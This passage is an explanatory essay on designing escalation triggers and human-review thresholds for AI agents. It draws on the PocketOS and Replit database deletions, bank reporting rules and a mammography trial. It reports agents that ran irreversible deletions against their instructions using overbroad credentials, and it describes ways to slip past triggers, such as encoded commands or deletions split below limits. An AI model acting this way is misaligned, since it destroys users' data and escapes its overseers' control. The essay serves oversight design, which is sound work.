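# Designing escalation triggers that send high-stakes AI decisions to humans

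## What an escalation trigger is and how it can fail

An escalation trigger is a rule that stops an AI system from acting alone on a case and sends the case to a human. Designers need these rules mainly for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out a task in many steps. Agents run commands, edit files and call other companies' services, and no one looks at most of what they do. Requiring a person to approve every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but with no approval at all, people would learn of a bad step only from its consequences. US banks have worked under comparable rules since the 1970s, and much of the evidence on how triggers fail comes from their experience.

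The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 shows what an escalation trigger is for. PocketOS, a small company that runs a rental management platform, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April the agent deleted the production database, which the company's customers relied on, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the trouble began with a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes.

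Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing another problem. Railway's API ran the command immediately and offered no undo, although the same deletion through the company's dashboard would have been delayed 48 hours. Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data and that the backups had only looked unavailable.

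PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, but it ran one anyway, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Fortune (2025) had described a similar case nine months earlier, in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. In both cases, the rule was text that the model could read and then fail to follow. An escalation trigger has to block the command from outside the model until a person has answered.

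### The parts of an escalation system

Such a system consists of a signal, a threshold, a queue, a reviewer, a decision and a record. We can trace the PocketOS deletion through each part.

The signal is whatever the system can observe about an action before it takes effect. The signals here were that the command was a deletion, that it targeted a production volume although the problem was in staging, and that the token gave far more access than the job needed. Ordinary access control would have made little use of them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing authorisation systems judge one request at a time, checking whether this user may perform this action on this resource. The token was valid, so the deletion passed that check. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and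 later sends a message outside the company. Each act may be permissible alone, so a system has to keep a record of the first to flag the second.

The threshold is the value of a score, amount or probability at which the trigger fires. Many triggers combine a numerical threshold with a fixed list of actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule of this sort:

$$\text{Escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

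The agent must stop if its estimated probability of success falls below a confidence threshold τ, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. In the PocketOS case, the confidence threshold would probably have failed, since an agent that considers a deletion reasonable has no reason to report low confidence. The spending limit would have failed because deleting a volume costs almost nothing. The list would have worked if it had included Railway's deletion command.

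Once the trigger fires, the case joins a queue, and the designer has to decide what happens while it waits. Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that if the agent carries on working, a rejection may arrive after later steps have already built on the disputed one, but if everything stops, a single doubtful case holds up unrelated work. The designer also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, an action continues only if a reviewer approves it. A rejected action ends, and one whose request times out is either ended or held longer.

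The reviewer is a named person with the evidence and the power to act on it. Jarmak wants each escalation to include a question the reviewer can answer in one line, along with the outcome at stake, the options, a recommendation and why the system cannot decide for itself. In the PocketOS case, a usable message might have read: "The agent wants to delete a production volume holding live customer data to fix a login problem in staging. Allow?" Jarmak adds that the reviewer must be able to reject the work, narrow it or ask for more evidence, because naming someone without those powers "assigns accountability without control".

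A reviewer can do more than approve or reject an action. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. A reviewer at PocketOS could have restricted the agent to the staging environment and let it continue working on the original problem. The software must also enforce the reviewer's decision. Jarmak built an approval queue for actions that an agent was not permitted to take alone, but an audit then found that some scripts went ahead when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the check that the queue was supposed to enforce.

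The last component is a record of what the agent proposed, who decided, on what evidence, and what happened afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, proposes logging every approval under a named person so that an organisation can trace careless approvals to whoever gave them. A log of escalated cases omits those the trigger missed, so Jarmak recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged actions.

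### Before the act, after it, or at the model's request

The six parts can be arranged in different ways, depending on when the human comes in and who starts the process.

When approval is required before an action, the system suspends the action until a person authorises it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* reserves this for sensitive, irreversible or high-impact steps, such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Waiting for approval delays every escalated case, including the harmless ones.

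Review after the act lets the system proceed and has a person check the result. This is faster, but it protects people only while the act can be undone. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through its programming interface now take 48 hours to become final, which leaves time to reverse them. Someone would notice an outage like the one at PocketOS well within two days, but a quieter error, such as the deletion of an archive that people open once a quarter, could go unnoticed until it was permanent. Railway's own agent also holds all destructive operations for the user's review before they take effect.

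In the third arrangement, the model itself requests help. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) separates these requests, which come up while the agent is running, from checkpoints that a developer fixes in advance. An agent's request goes first to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates several agents and decides whether a human needs to see the request. A model can flag an odd situation that no developer listed, but only if it recognises that it is in difficulty. The PocketOS agent had concluded that deletion would help, so it would not have requested help.

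### Counting the errors

A trigger can fail by not escalating a case that needs a human (a miss, or false negative) or by escalating one that does not (a false alarm, or false positive). Precision is the share of escalated cases that need a human, and the base rate is the share of all cases that do. The base rate affects what a reviewer sees more than most people expect.

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, of which 100 need a human. Its trigger catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it misses 10 decisions that need a human and sends reviewers 10,089 cases, of which 9,999 are false alarms and only 90, or 0.9%, need a human. At three minutes a case, reviewing them all would take about 504 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 63 people.

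The table varies the example while keeping the catch rate at 90%.

| Cases needing a human, per 1,000,000 | Share of other cases wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

The first and last rows describe the same trigger. Its precision rises from under 1% to nearly half only because the cases it is meant to catch are a hundred times more common. A vendor's test on a sample rich in dangerous cases can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the review queue a buyer will face. Jarmak asks teams to convert error rates into an expected number of human cases before they settle on a threshold, and warns that overall accuracy is misleading when most actions are harmless. The trigger in the first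 row gets about 99.0% of all decisions right, whereas a trigger that never fired would get 99.99% right and catch nothing. Whether missed cases or false alarms deserve more weight depends on the consequences of each.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 actions a 90% chance of success, about 900 of them succeed. Any trigger based on the model's own confidence depends on calibration. Suppose the rule escalates everything below 90%, and the model reports 95% for a class of actions that succeed only 70% of the time. They all pass without review, and the failures among them are misses.

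### What bank reporting adds

US financial institutions follow two reporting rules that resemble escalation triggers. They must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The federal regulation, the eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, sets the amount, so the institution doesn't have to make a judgement. The Treasury is considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Institutions file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they judge that activity may be criminal, which can take considerable work. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance in Norway, follows three cases from an ordinary claim through a fraud inquiry to a laundering inquiry, in which investigators considered innocent explanations before they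 filed.

Banks also run internal alert systems with much the same parts as an AI trigger. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) gives an example in which a first tier of monitoring flags transactions above $10,000 or just below it, such as $9,999, and an analyst then decides which flags to send to headquarters. Four kinds of failure are well known from such systems.

Threshold gaming means changing behaviour or figures to stay just below a threshold. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) explains that a money launderer who knows the limit can move the largest sums that still escape notice, and so needs fewer transactions.

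Structuring means splitting one reportable act into smaller ones that each fall below the threshold. US law forbids doing this to evade a currency report, according to the manual for bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of federal regulators.

Defensive over-reporting means reporting cases one does not find suspicious, to avoid blame for not reporting them. In a June 2026 letter that Orrick (2026) summarises, members of Congress who want lighter rules complained that enforcement pushes banks to focus their compliance work on limiting liability instead of finding risk.

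Alert fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as mostly false alerts accumulate. In the example above, a reviewer sees 111 false alarms for every real case. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how reviewers facing such volume come to approve by reflex.

Bank reporting is a useful comparison because it has combined a fixed rule with judgement for decades, at national scale, against people with money at stake. However, a CTR is due within 15 days after the transaction, under the eCFR's *Filing of reports*, so it informs the authorities but doesn't stop the transaction. This makes it a better guide to review after an action than to approval before one. A bank also reports to the state about its customers, whereas an AI system may be reporting on its own action to the people who could forbid it. The bank has reason to file too much, but an agent bent on finishing its task may have reason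 to escalate too little, and it supplies much of the evidence that the reviewer will read. An agent can also stay below a threshold without intending to. If it clears out a database one table at a time, each deletion can fall below a limit on large deletions, just as a launderer's small deposits fall below the reporting threshold.

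## Where to set the threshold

A threshold on an agent's confidence belongs at the point where a review costs as much as the errors it would prevent on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive that point for an agent that either carries out its own decision or hands it to a person. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c_l the cost of the reviewer's labour and c_w the cost of a wrong act. Escalating costs c_l whether or not the agent would have been right. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × c_w. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

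$$c_l < (1-p)\,c_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the agent should escalate any decision it is less than 95% likely to get right. At 90%, the expected loss from acting alone is $10, so a $5 review is worthwhile. At 97%, the expected loss is $3, so the agent should act alone. If an error costs only $20, the threshold drops to 75% and neither decision needs a reviewer.

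A designer can use the same ratio to decide how many false alarms to accept. At a threshold of 0.95, a borderline case has a 5% chance of being wrong, so 19 out of 20 borderline reviews will find nothing to correct, but the reviews still pay for themselves. The trigger in the earlier example flagged 10,089 cases a day to catch 90 that needed a human. At $5 a review, each case caught costs about $560, which is worthwhile if an error costs $1,000 but not if it costs $100.

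*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, requires the penalty for declining to be higher than the penalty for a correct answer and lower than the penalty for a wrong one. The limit is tighter for a yes-or-no decision. An agent that picks the likelier option is right at least half the time, so a review is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

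### A reviewer who makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has always been right. If the reviewer decides wrongly with probability e, escalating costs c_l plus an average of e × c_w, and the rule becomes

$$p < 1-e-\frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

A fallible reviewer should receive fewer cases than a perfect one. If a review costs $5, an error costs $100 and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The agent that was 90% likely to be right should now decide the case itself, because acting costs $10 on average, while escalating costs $15 ($5 for the review and $10 for the reviewer's mistakes).

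In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same rule for a different problem, in which a small "junior" model can pass its task to a stronger "senior" one partway through. At the final step, the junior should hand over if its chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the probability that the senior is right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. Substituting 1 − e for q, c_l for γ and c_w for L gives the formula above.

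If the junior model has taken t of T steps and each further step adds a penalty of κ, handing over now also avoids a penalty of (T − t)κ, so the threshold rises by (T − t)κ/L. In Shaikh's simulation, the penalties are 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of 40 steps, and the senior is right 90% of the time. The threshold falls from 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last.

Following that rule literally leads to escalating too soon. The simulated junior begins each task with a 60% chance of success, so it handed over 62% of tasks at the very first step, when a few more steps would have shown which ones were going well. It handed over 68% in all, and the system got 93.4% right. Under a policy that accounted for the value of waiting, the junior handed over 40% and the system got 96.0% right. Waiting is safe in this model because only the final answer can do harm. If an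 agent can delete a volume at step five, the decision to escalate has to come before that step.

Designers should measure the reviewer's error rate on the kind of cases that reach the reviewer, which are usually harder than average. Shaikh also ran two real coding models on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of them overall, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the smaller model had failed. A designer who put 80.9% into the formula would overestimate how much the larger model helps on hard tasks. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing the threshold also changes the mix of cases human reviewers see, and so may change their success rate.

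The formula also assumes that the reviewer's judgement replaces the agent's. In an approval gate, the reviewer can only allow or stop a proposed act, so harm occurs only if the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses the error. Let m be the chance that a reviewer approves a wrong act, and suppose mistaken refusals cost little. The threshold is then 1 − c_l/((1 − m)c_w). With m at 10% and the same $5 and $100, it is 0.944, barely below the 0.95 for a perfect reviewer. This formula suits decisions such as whether to run a destructive command, where a wrong refusal usually means only a delay, while the replacement formula is better for loan applications, where a wrong refusal is also an error.

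### When there are more cases than reviewers

Neither formula limits the number of cases that can qualify for review. If reviewers can handle only K cases a day, the system should rank the cases by the expected benefit of review and send the top K. When the reviewer replaces the agent, the benefit of reviewing case i is

$$b_i = (1-p_i-e_i)\,c_{w,i}-c_l$$

The table applies this to four invented cases with a $5 review.

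| Case | Chance the agent is right | Reviewer's error rate | Cost of an error | Benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two advertising headlines | 52% | 45% | $200 | $1 |
| Filing an expense under the right category | 60% | 5% | $20 | $2 |
| Approving a customer's refund | 80% | 5% | $300 | $40 |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 97% | 1% | $10,000 | $195 |

All four cases are worth reviewing if reviewers have time. If they have time for only two, escalating the most uncertain cases would pick the headline and the expense, for a total benefit of $3. Ranking by benefit would pick the refund and the bank details, for $235. Reviewing the headline, the most uncertain case, adds little because the reviewer is little better than the agent at guessing which headline customers will prefer. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) proposed a similar triage score, which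 compares the algorithm's expected error on each case with the human's.

The refund takes the last of the two slots, so reviewing a new case must be worth more than $40 to displace it. The system can add that $40 to the cost of every review, raising it from $5 to $45. The threshold for refunds then falls from 0.933 to 0.80. For changes of bank details, it falls only from 0.9895 to 0.9855, because $40 is small compared with a $10,000 error. When reviewers are scarce, they should therefore mainly skip cases where errors cost little. If some reviews take longer than others, the system should rank cases by benefit per minute.

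*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team in which each minute spent checking one AI draft delays every draft behind it, so each check causes more delay when the team is busy. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows. The reviewer who minimises total losses then raises the error risk above which drafts are checked from 10.6% to 32.9%, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold on the probability of being right from 0.894 to 0.671. As a result, more errors pass unchecked just as errors become more common. This result comes from a queueing model rather than from observing reviewers. It follows from holding the team's size fixed and doesn't require reviewers to be lazy or biased.

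*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies set a maximum caseload for each reviewer and, when cases exceed it, slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Ranking works for a daily batch of independent approvals. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that it can fail when several agents wait on one person. Each agent in the paper lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person or do other work. Answering one question delays all the others, and the harm from that delay depends on what the waiting agents can do in the meantime, so no score computed for each agent separately gives the best order. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the loss under this method was on average within 0.07% of the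 minimum, and 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Every version of the rule needs p, which the system can only estimate. If every estimate is too high by μ, the agent escalates when p + μ is below the threshold τ, or equivalently when p is below τ − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in their second theorem that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that overestimates p by ten percentage points acts alone whenever the true p is above 0.85. At 0.86, it skips a $5 review and takes on an expected loss of $14. An agent that underestimates p by ten points never produces an estimate above 0.90, so it escalates everything.

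DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the same language model can be overconfident on one kind of task and underconfident on another, so a designer has to measure the bias separately for each kind of task instead of subtracting a constant.

Shaikh gives an upper limit on the extra cost per case at the break-even threshold, whatever the pattern of errors in the probability estimates. The limit is L, the cost of a wrong decision, times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. If a wrong decision costs $100 and the average gap is five points, the limit is $5 a case, as much as the review itself. The worst cases are those where the agent is wrong but looks certain. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so an operator watching only the queue might have thought the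 agent needed less help.

The estimates don't have to be equally accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the basic rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Ranking cases under limited capacity requires more precise estimates, since an agent that is 97% sure has three times the expected loss of one that is 99% sure.

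### How the rule developed

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it, and worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the basic rule, known as Chow's rule, that a system should reject a case when the probability of the most likely label is no higher than 1 − c, where an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Setting c to c_l/c_w gives the $5 and $100 calculation.

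Chow assumed that the system had exact probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues later showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a different approach, by Pietraszek, that minimises cost while keeping the rejection rate below a set value, an early form of the limit on reviewer capacity. Selective classification, which Geifman and El-Yaniv applied to deep neural networks in 2017, trades the share of cases a system answers against its error rate on those cases.

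These methods were designed with little regard for whoever received the rejected case. Madras and colleagues criticised this in 2018 and proposed learning to defer, which trains the classifier and the routing rule together and counts the human's errors towards the loss. Others extended the idea from one human to a team. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reviews this history and adds unequal costs for the two kinds of error and a limit on each analyst's caseload, both of which fraud departments need.

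The DeCCaF system estimates how likely the classifier and each analyst are to be right on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once within their capacity limits. In tests on synthetic bank account applications with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by a reported 8.4% on average. In the scenario that penalized missed fraud most heavily, one of six, it did no better than assigning cases at random. Real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones, so the 8.4% is weak evidence about what a bank would save.

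Alves and colleagues also object to training the classifier and the routing rule together, because the classifier then learns to neglect the cases that humans usually take. If several analysts are away, it has to decide the cases it handles worst.

### When nobody knows what an error costs

The main objection to this approach is that c_w is a guess. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat both costs as known and fixed. A bank can estimate the cost of a mistaken refund, but the cost of losing a hospital's records or falsely accusing a customer is much harder to estimate, and people who agree on every fact may still give estimates that differ tenfold.

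With a $5 review and a perfect reviewer, tenfold differences have this effect:

| Assumed cost of an error | Threshold | Error risk the agent may take alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| $100 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| $1,000 | 0.995 | 1 in 200 |
| $10,000 | 0.9995 | 1 in 2,000 |

Each time the cost of an error rises tenfold, the threshold moves less than it did before, but the risk it permits always falls tenfold. The effect of misjudging that cost depends on how many cases lie between the right threshold and the one in use. Suppose the agent is 97% likely to be right on each of 1,000 cases. If an error costs $1,000 but the designer assumed $100, the agent acts on all of them without review, and about 30 errors cost $30,000. Reviews would have cost $5,000, so the low guess wastes about $25,000. If an error costs $100 but the designer assumed $1,000, the company spends $5,000 on reviews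 to prevent about $3,000 of errors, so the high guess wastes about $2,000.

In general, an unnecessary review wastes at most the price of the review, while skipping a needed one can cost as much as the harm it would have prevented. This gives designers a reason to set the threshold at the upper end of the plausible range, as long as reviewers have time to spare and don't tire under the extra load. Disagreement about the cost of an error also affects only some cases. If one side prices an error at $100 and the other at $10,000, both would escalate a case at 90% confidence, and they would disagree only about cases between 95% and 99.95%.

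Some designers set a maximum error rate instead of estimating how much harm each error does. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) aims to automate as many tasks as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below the organisation's tolerance. In its setting, the AI may try several times before a verifier passes its answer. A stricter pass mark doesn't always lower the error rate, so the organisation has to measure the error rate directly.

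Chatrath and colleagues choose the policy that requires the least human review while meeting a reliability target for the humans and the AI together. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to review and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. The method also gives the minimum accuracy reviewers need. If an agent keeps 70 of every 100 cases and gets 56 right, its reviewers must get at least 20 of the other 30 right to reach 76.

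A target still implies a judgment about how bad an error is. Anyone who pays $5 for a review and sets the threshold at 0.99 is implicitly treating an error as a $500 loss. Alves and colleagues took a common industry-style goal, to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants, and calculated that under it one missed fraud counts as much as about 17 or 18 wrongful rejections. Working out this tradeoff lets people check whether they accept it. A target for the average failure rate also counts every failure equally, so a system could meet it while causing a rare disaster. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow a separate limit on the probability of severe events.

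For some acts, a flat rule of always asking a human is better than any threshold. If an error costs $10,000 or more, the threshold is so close to 1 that nobody can tell whether the agent is reliable enough to meet it. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less than once in 2,000 acts, a tester needs about 6,000 acts in a row without an error, and few companies do something like deleting a production database that often. If the agent overestimates its reliability by even one percentage point, a threshold of 0.9995 becomes 0.9895 in practice, which permits about twenty times the intended risk.

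The flat rule is also affordable because such deletions are rare. If a company's agents propose 200 a year, reviewing them all costs $1,000, which is worth paying if it prevents one $100,000 loss in a century. Applying the same rule to a million decisions a day, at three minutes each, would take 50,000 hours of review daily. The reviewer also has to improve the outcome. As c_w grows, the threshold for a reviewer who replaces the agent levels off at 1 − e, so no harm is large enough to justify handing a decision to someone more likely to get it wrong. For an approval gate, the threshold approaches 1, and even a fallible reviewer is worth asking if mistaken refusals do little harm.

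Irreversible and high-impact actions are the usual candidates for such a rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds external, novel and low-confidence ones.

A poor risk score can also turn a threshold into a flat rule without anyone intending it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and counted letting a forbidden action through as 50 times worse than a false alarm. The best policy under this weighting was to escalate almost everything, because catching every dangerous action meant flagging nearly every safe one as well. Turan notes that a lower ratio would have favored a different policy.

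People may also disagree about which actions belong on an "always ask" list. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. These roles only stand in for real people, but the gap is large enough that a company should have several people draw up the list and settle their differences before an agent is waiting for an answer.

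## What a trigger can detect, and how to recognise a real dilemma

The simplest signal a trigger can use is a list of acts that always need approval. A trigger can also use spending limits, the model's confidence, a separate risk classifier, disagreement between models, or the novelty of the case. Each signal misses some cases that another would catch, so rules like the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combine several.

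### What each signal catches and misses

One kind of trigger checks each command an agent proposes against a list of patterns for irreversible acts, which people wrote in advance. It works regardless of how confident the agent is, and anyone can see why it fired. But it misses acts that nobody listed and listed acts that are disguised. The 125 coding-agent actions that Turan collected include commands that hide a deletion in encoded text, which a rule that looks for the delete command would let through. They also include the deletion of node_modules, a folder of downloaded packages. The same rule would stop this deletion, even though a developer can restore the folder with one command.

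A spending limit compares the price of an action with an allowance. It catches a large purchase and, if it tracks total spending, an agent stuck in a loop of paid requests. It misses harm that has no price and costs that build up after the check. An agent that rents a server at $2 an hour has spent almost nothing at the time of the check, but the bill reaches about $17,500 in a year if nobody turns the server off.

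A trigger can use the model's stated confidence or a measure of how consistently it gives the same answer. Either signal catches cases in which confidence is low but misses confident errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its true accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

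A risk classifier is a second model that scores the proposed action, as in Anthropic's Claude Code. Because it doesn't rely on the agent's own assessment, it can flag a deletion that the agent assessed as sensible, as well as dangerous actions that nobody listed. But it scores only the information it receives, so it may rate a deletion as routine if the designer passes it the command but not the fact that the target holds customer records. A better model may also help less than expected. Turan first used Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to score the actions that simple rules could not settle. With the larger Sonnet, the trigger could safely let through only a small fraction of these deliberately difficult actions.

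A designer can use disagreement as a signal by putting the same question to several models and escalating if their answers differ. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 73% of cases, and only 1 in 730 of those unanimous answers is wrong. The other 27% of cases go to a human. But errors are unlikely to be independent when the models were trained on much the same text. If 5% of cases mislead all three models, none of those cases will be escalated.

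A novelty signal measures how far a case is from the cases the system has handled before. It can catch circumstances that nobody planned for, but it also fires on harmless changes, such as a new supplier's first invoice. It misses mistakes that the system has made many times. If an agent has already shared customer files through a public link fifty times without anyone noticing, doing it again will not register as novel.

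### What each added condition costs

A rule that escalates a case if any condition holds has fewer misses than any of its conditions alone, but it accumulates their false alarms. If condition *i* wrongly flags a share a_i of harmless cases, and the conditions fire independently, the share that reaches reviewers is

$$1-\prod_i (1-a_i)$$

The table applies this to 10,000 harmless actions a day, with invented rates and three minutes for each review.

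| Condition added | Share it flags alone | False alarms a day in total | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible act | 0.5% | 50 | 2.5 hours |
| Spending limit | 0.5% | 100 | 5 hours |
| Low confidence | 4% | 496 | 25 hours |
| High risk score | 2% | 686 | 34 hours |
| Models disagree | 5% | 1,152 | 58 hours |
| Novel case | 3% | 1,417 | 71 hours |

The total could be as low as 500 false alarms if the conditions tended to fire on the same actions, and as high as 1,500 if they never did, because the six rates would then add up to 15%.

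In the example, the novelty condition adds 265 false alarms. If it also catches one dangerous action a day that the other five conditions miss, catching that action takes 266 reviews, which cost $1,330 at $5 each. The condition is worthwhile only if the action would have done more than $1,330 of damage. If the other conditions already catch everything it catches, it only adds work. A team therefore needs to know what each condition catches that the others miss, and can learn this from a log that records every condition that held, not just the first.

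Another way to limit the volume of escalations is to combine signals before applying a threshold. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, multiplies the severity of a decision's possible impact by the doubt about the evidence, much like the expected loss in the previous section. Separately, the system escalates or declines to answer, even when its confidence score is high, if the risk is too high or if the sources behind the decision lack the necessary legal or institutional authority, apply to a different jurisdiction, or conflict. Sarker tested the framework only on synthetic decisions, so it is better evidence of how to structure a rule than of how well the rule would perform.

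### Routing by risk score in breast screening

The best evidence on outcomes comes from medicine. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this procedure or to a system in which an AI score decided whether one or two radiologists read the images.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening system in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The riskiest 1% carried an extra flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination received the usual two readings, so a technical failure led to more human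 attention.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In the trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main measure of what the system missed is interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

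Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the system passed. A press release carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes this as a 12% reduction. Because the interval includes an increase of up to 18%, the trial shows that the system was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

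An interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found that the 7.2% of examinations scoring 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group. About one in 14 of these examinations led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 7 or below. This comparison probably makes the score look slightly better than it is, because each low-scoring examination had only one reader, who knew that the score was low.

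The cut-off also produced a smaller workload than the software's makers had planned. They had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of the Swedish examinations scored 10. A company that copies another organisation's threshold could just as easily receive more cases than it expected.

The extra cancers may not be due to routing at all, because the software also marked suspicious areas on the images and showed radiologists the risk scores. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers more alert to high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, so they did not simply obey the software. But no group in the trial had routing without the other AI help, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation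 or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

Every woman in MASAI also had at least one radiologist look at her images. A wrongly low score therefore removed only the second opinion, whereas an AI agent usually acts with no human check if its trigger doesn't fire. A Spanish trial came closer to that arrangement by having no radiologist read low-risk examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read about a third of the examinations. According to cancer.fr (2026), their workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to pass the trial's test for recalls.

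### Three reasons to ask a human

Whether a woman has breast cancer is a question of fact that a biopsy or time usually answers. An agent may also need a human because values conflict or because it lacks the authority to decide, and a confidence score may not reflect either problem.

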